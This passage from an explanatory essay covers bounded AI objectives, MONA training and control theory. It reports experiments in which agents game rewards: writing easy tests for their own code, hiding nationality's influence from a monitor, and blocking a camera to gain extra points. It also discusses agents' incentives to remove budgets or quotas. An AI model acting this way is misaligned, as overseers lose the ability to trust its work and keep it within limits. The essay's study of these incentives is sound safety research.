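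This agent has no reason to guard the machine. It has already allowed for a breakdown, and preventing one would push the average above 100 unless the agent made fewer paperclips elsewhere. Bostrom's argument that a maximiser always gains from one more check therefore doesn't apply to this agent.

But the customer never gets 100 paperclips, because the bin ends up with 0, 120 or 240. Pihlakas's squared-deviation formula would give this plan an average score of −4,400, while a hand press that always made 80 would score −400. The formula penalises unpredictable results, which is better for the customer but also gives the agent a reason to seek certainty.

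This agent could also do something drastic while still meeting its target on average, as could Armstrong's agent that kept its expected utility within a range. The project's answer is that many plans usually hit a target while only a few reach a maximum, so a designer can add rules for choosing among the plans that hit the target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several totals at once and suggests using the remaining freedom for safety criteria. For example, an agent could prefer the plan that changes its surroundings least.

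This is an advantage over a maximiser, which must give up some of its score whenever a safety rule excludes its best plan. But much of the safety then comes from those extra rules. The guarantee of hitting the target also holds only if the agent can correctly predict the results of its actions, which is easy for one machine with two settings but very hard for an agent working on the internet.

### Rewarding only the next step

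A short planning horizon would remove most of an agent's reasons to hoard, but it could also make the agent useless for long tasks. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way round this. During training, the agent learns from the reward for its current step and ignores later rewards. An overseer who looks ahead adds approval for steps that seem useful for the future.

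MONA replaces the usual discounted sum of rewards with just two terms, both for the current step:

immediate reward + approval

Suppose acquiring a stock of spare paperclips reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 today and prevents an expected loss of 0.05 next week. An ordinary agent that hardly discounts the future should acquire it. A MONA agent doesn't count the 0.05, so it acquires the stock only if the overseer's approval adds more than 0.01 to its reward. The overseer can approve five spare paperclips and refuse the next hundred, and so decides how large the reserve should be.

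The researchers tested MONA in three settings where an early action could make later rewards easier to get:

- **Writing tests.** A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate tests that it hadn't written.
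- **Loan decisions.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. Nationality always predicted the rewarded answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to let it influence the summary in a way that a monitor missed. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.
- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent in a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box there. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and finished.

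The camera in the third setting acts as a satiety signal. The long-horizon agent learned to block the camera and so prevent the signal, because a second point was worth far more than the 0.01 it lost on each extra step. The MONA agent received no immediate reward or approval for blocking the camera.

The overseer has to approve a step based on whether it looks sensible, not on how well it turns out. In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the decision. The cheating came back, because the summary could influence the copy.

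MONA therefore prevents an agent from learning excellent plans that nobody understands, as well as harmful ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a mistake and later admired, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step, and the agent still has a reason to make its current step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, which they think people can still monitor well enough.

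A language model's habits can also come from sources other than training. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The model still avoided mentioning nationality, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject before the experiment. Similarly, a model might have long-term aims before MONA training that the training does not remove.

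### Which limits an agent has a reason to remove

A limit can be part of what the agent is made of, part of its objective, or something people impose on it. An agent able to change itself would regard each of these differently.

| Where the limit is | Example | Reason to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's construction | A planning program that looks only ten steps ahead | Yes, if looking further would serve its objective and it can tell that this is so |
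| In the objective | A target, or a penalty for effort | Usually none, because removing it would score badly by the current objective |
| Outside the agent | A spending limit or storage quota | Yes, for as long as the limit keeps it from a better score |

The second row follows from Everitt and colleagues' result that a realistic agent judges any change to itself by the goal it already has. The result assumes that the agent makes nearly perfect choices, so it is less certain to hold for a real system.

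MONA is a partial exception to the first row. It builds in a short horizon, so the agent doesn't count the later benefits that a longer one would bring. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that when a MONA agent acts, it has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. The agent could still accept a longer horizon if the overseer approved the change, perhaps because the agent would then finish more work.

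However, a limit in the objective isn't automatically the best choice. It works only if the agent really has that objective, and in *BioBlue* language models often failed to keep to targets they had been given in writing. Metoyer's agents left their reset button alone once the penalty for each press was high enough, but a designer can penalise only the actions they have thought of. An outside limit doesn't require the agent to have the intended objective or the designer to foresee every action, and the operator can set and test it without knowing the agent's actual objective.

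An agent that has a reason to remove a limit may still be unable to do so. For example, a well-protected quota can hold against an agent that would be better off without it.

Bounded objectives and outside limits work well together. Suppose an agent with a target of 100 paperclips runs out of money after making 60. Its score is −1,600, the negative square of its 40-paperclip shortfall, so extra money could be worth up to 1,600 points. If the budget had covered all 100, extra money would have been worth almost nothing. An operator can therefore reduce the agent's incentive to resist a budget by making it large enough for the job. This wouldn't work with an agent whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, because every budget would be too small. This is a strong practical argument for the bounded goals Pihlakas proposes.

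### The case from control theory

The case for bounded objectives can rest on engineering, without examples from animals. Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a quantity near a chosen value, and engineers have long used it for engines, aircraft and chemical plants. A ship's autopilot, for example, holds a set course rather than steering as far north as possible.

The mathematics also shows when such a system goes wrong. Suppose a controller corrects a fraction k of the error at each step. The next error is then:

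e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t)

If a bin is 40 paperclips short and k is 0.5, the shortage shrinks to 20, then 10, then 5. If k is 2.5, the same shortage becomes an excess of 60, then a shortage of 90, and the swings keep growing. Ten copies that each make all the missing paperclips, as in the earlier example, have a combined k of 10. A bounded goal therefore doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour, but an engineer who knows k can predict these swings and prevent them.

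Control theory also has a standard way to limit effort, which Pihlakas's formula lacks. Engineers often minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the correction, u. For a single correction to an error of 40, that is:

(40 − u)² + c·u²

For an error of 40, the best correction is 40/(1 + c), where c sets the penalty on effort. With no penalty (c = 0), the controller corrects the whole 40. With c = 1, it corrects 20 and leaves the other 20 uncorrected. The correction is proportional to the error, so with c = 1 an error of 0.01 leads to a correction of only 0.005.

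This defence is stronger than the one from biology because it rests on proofs and long experience with machines, and it also makes the remaining difficulty clearer. An autopilot can only turn a rudder. Its designer chose the rudder, knows roughly how the ship will respond, and can measure every movement. A capable agent, by contrast, chooses its own means and can delegate, so a penalty on any single number u may miss most of its effort.

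The proofs also assume a controller that already has the goal of reducing the error. Developers would still have to show that training can produce an agent with that goal, and that the agent keeps it in situations unlike its training. A useful experiment would train an agent to hold a quantity near a target, let it succeed, and then offer it money, computing power and the chance to run copies of itself. If the agent turned these down even when they were free and might have made success slightly more certain, the result would support bounded objectives whether or not any animal behaves the same way.
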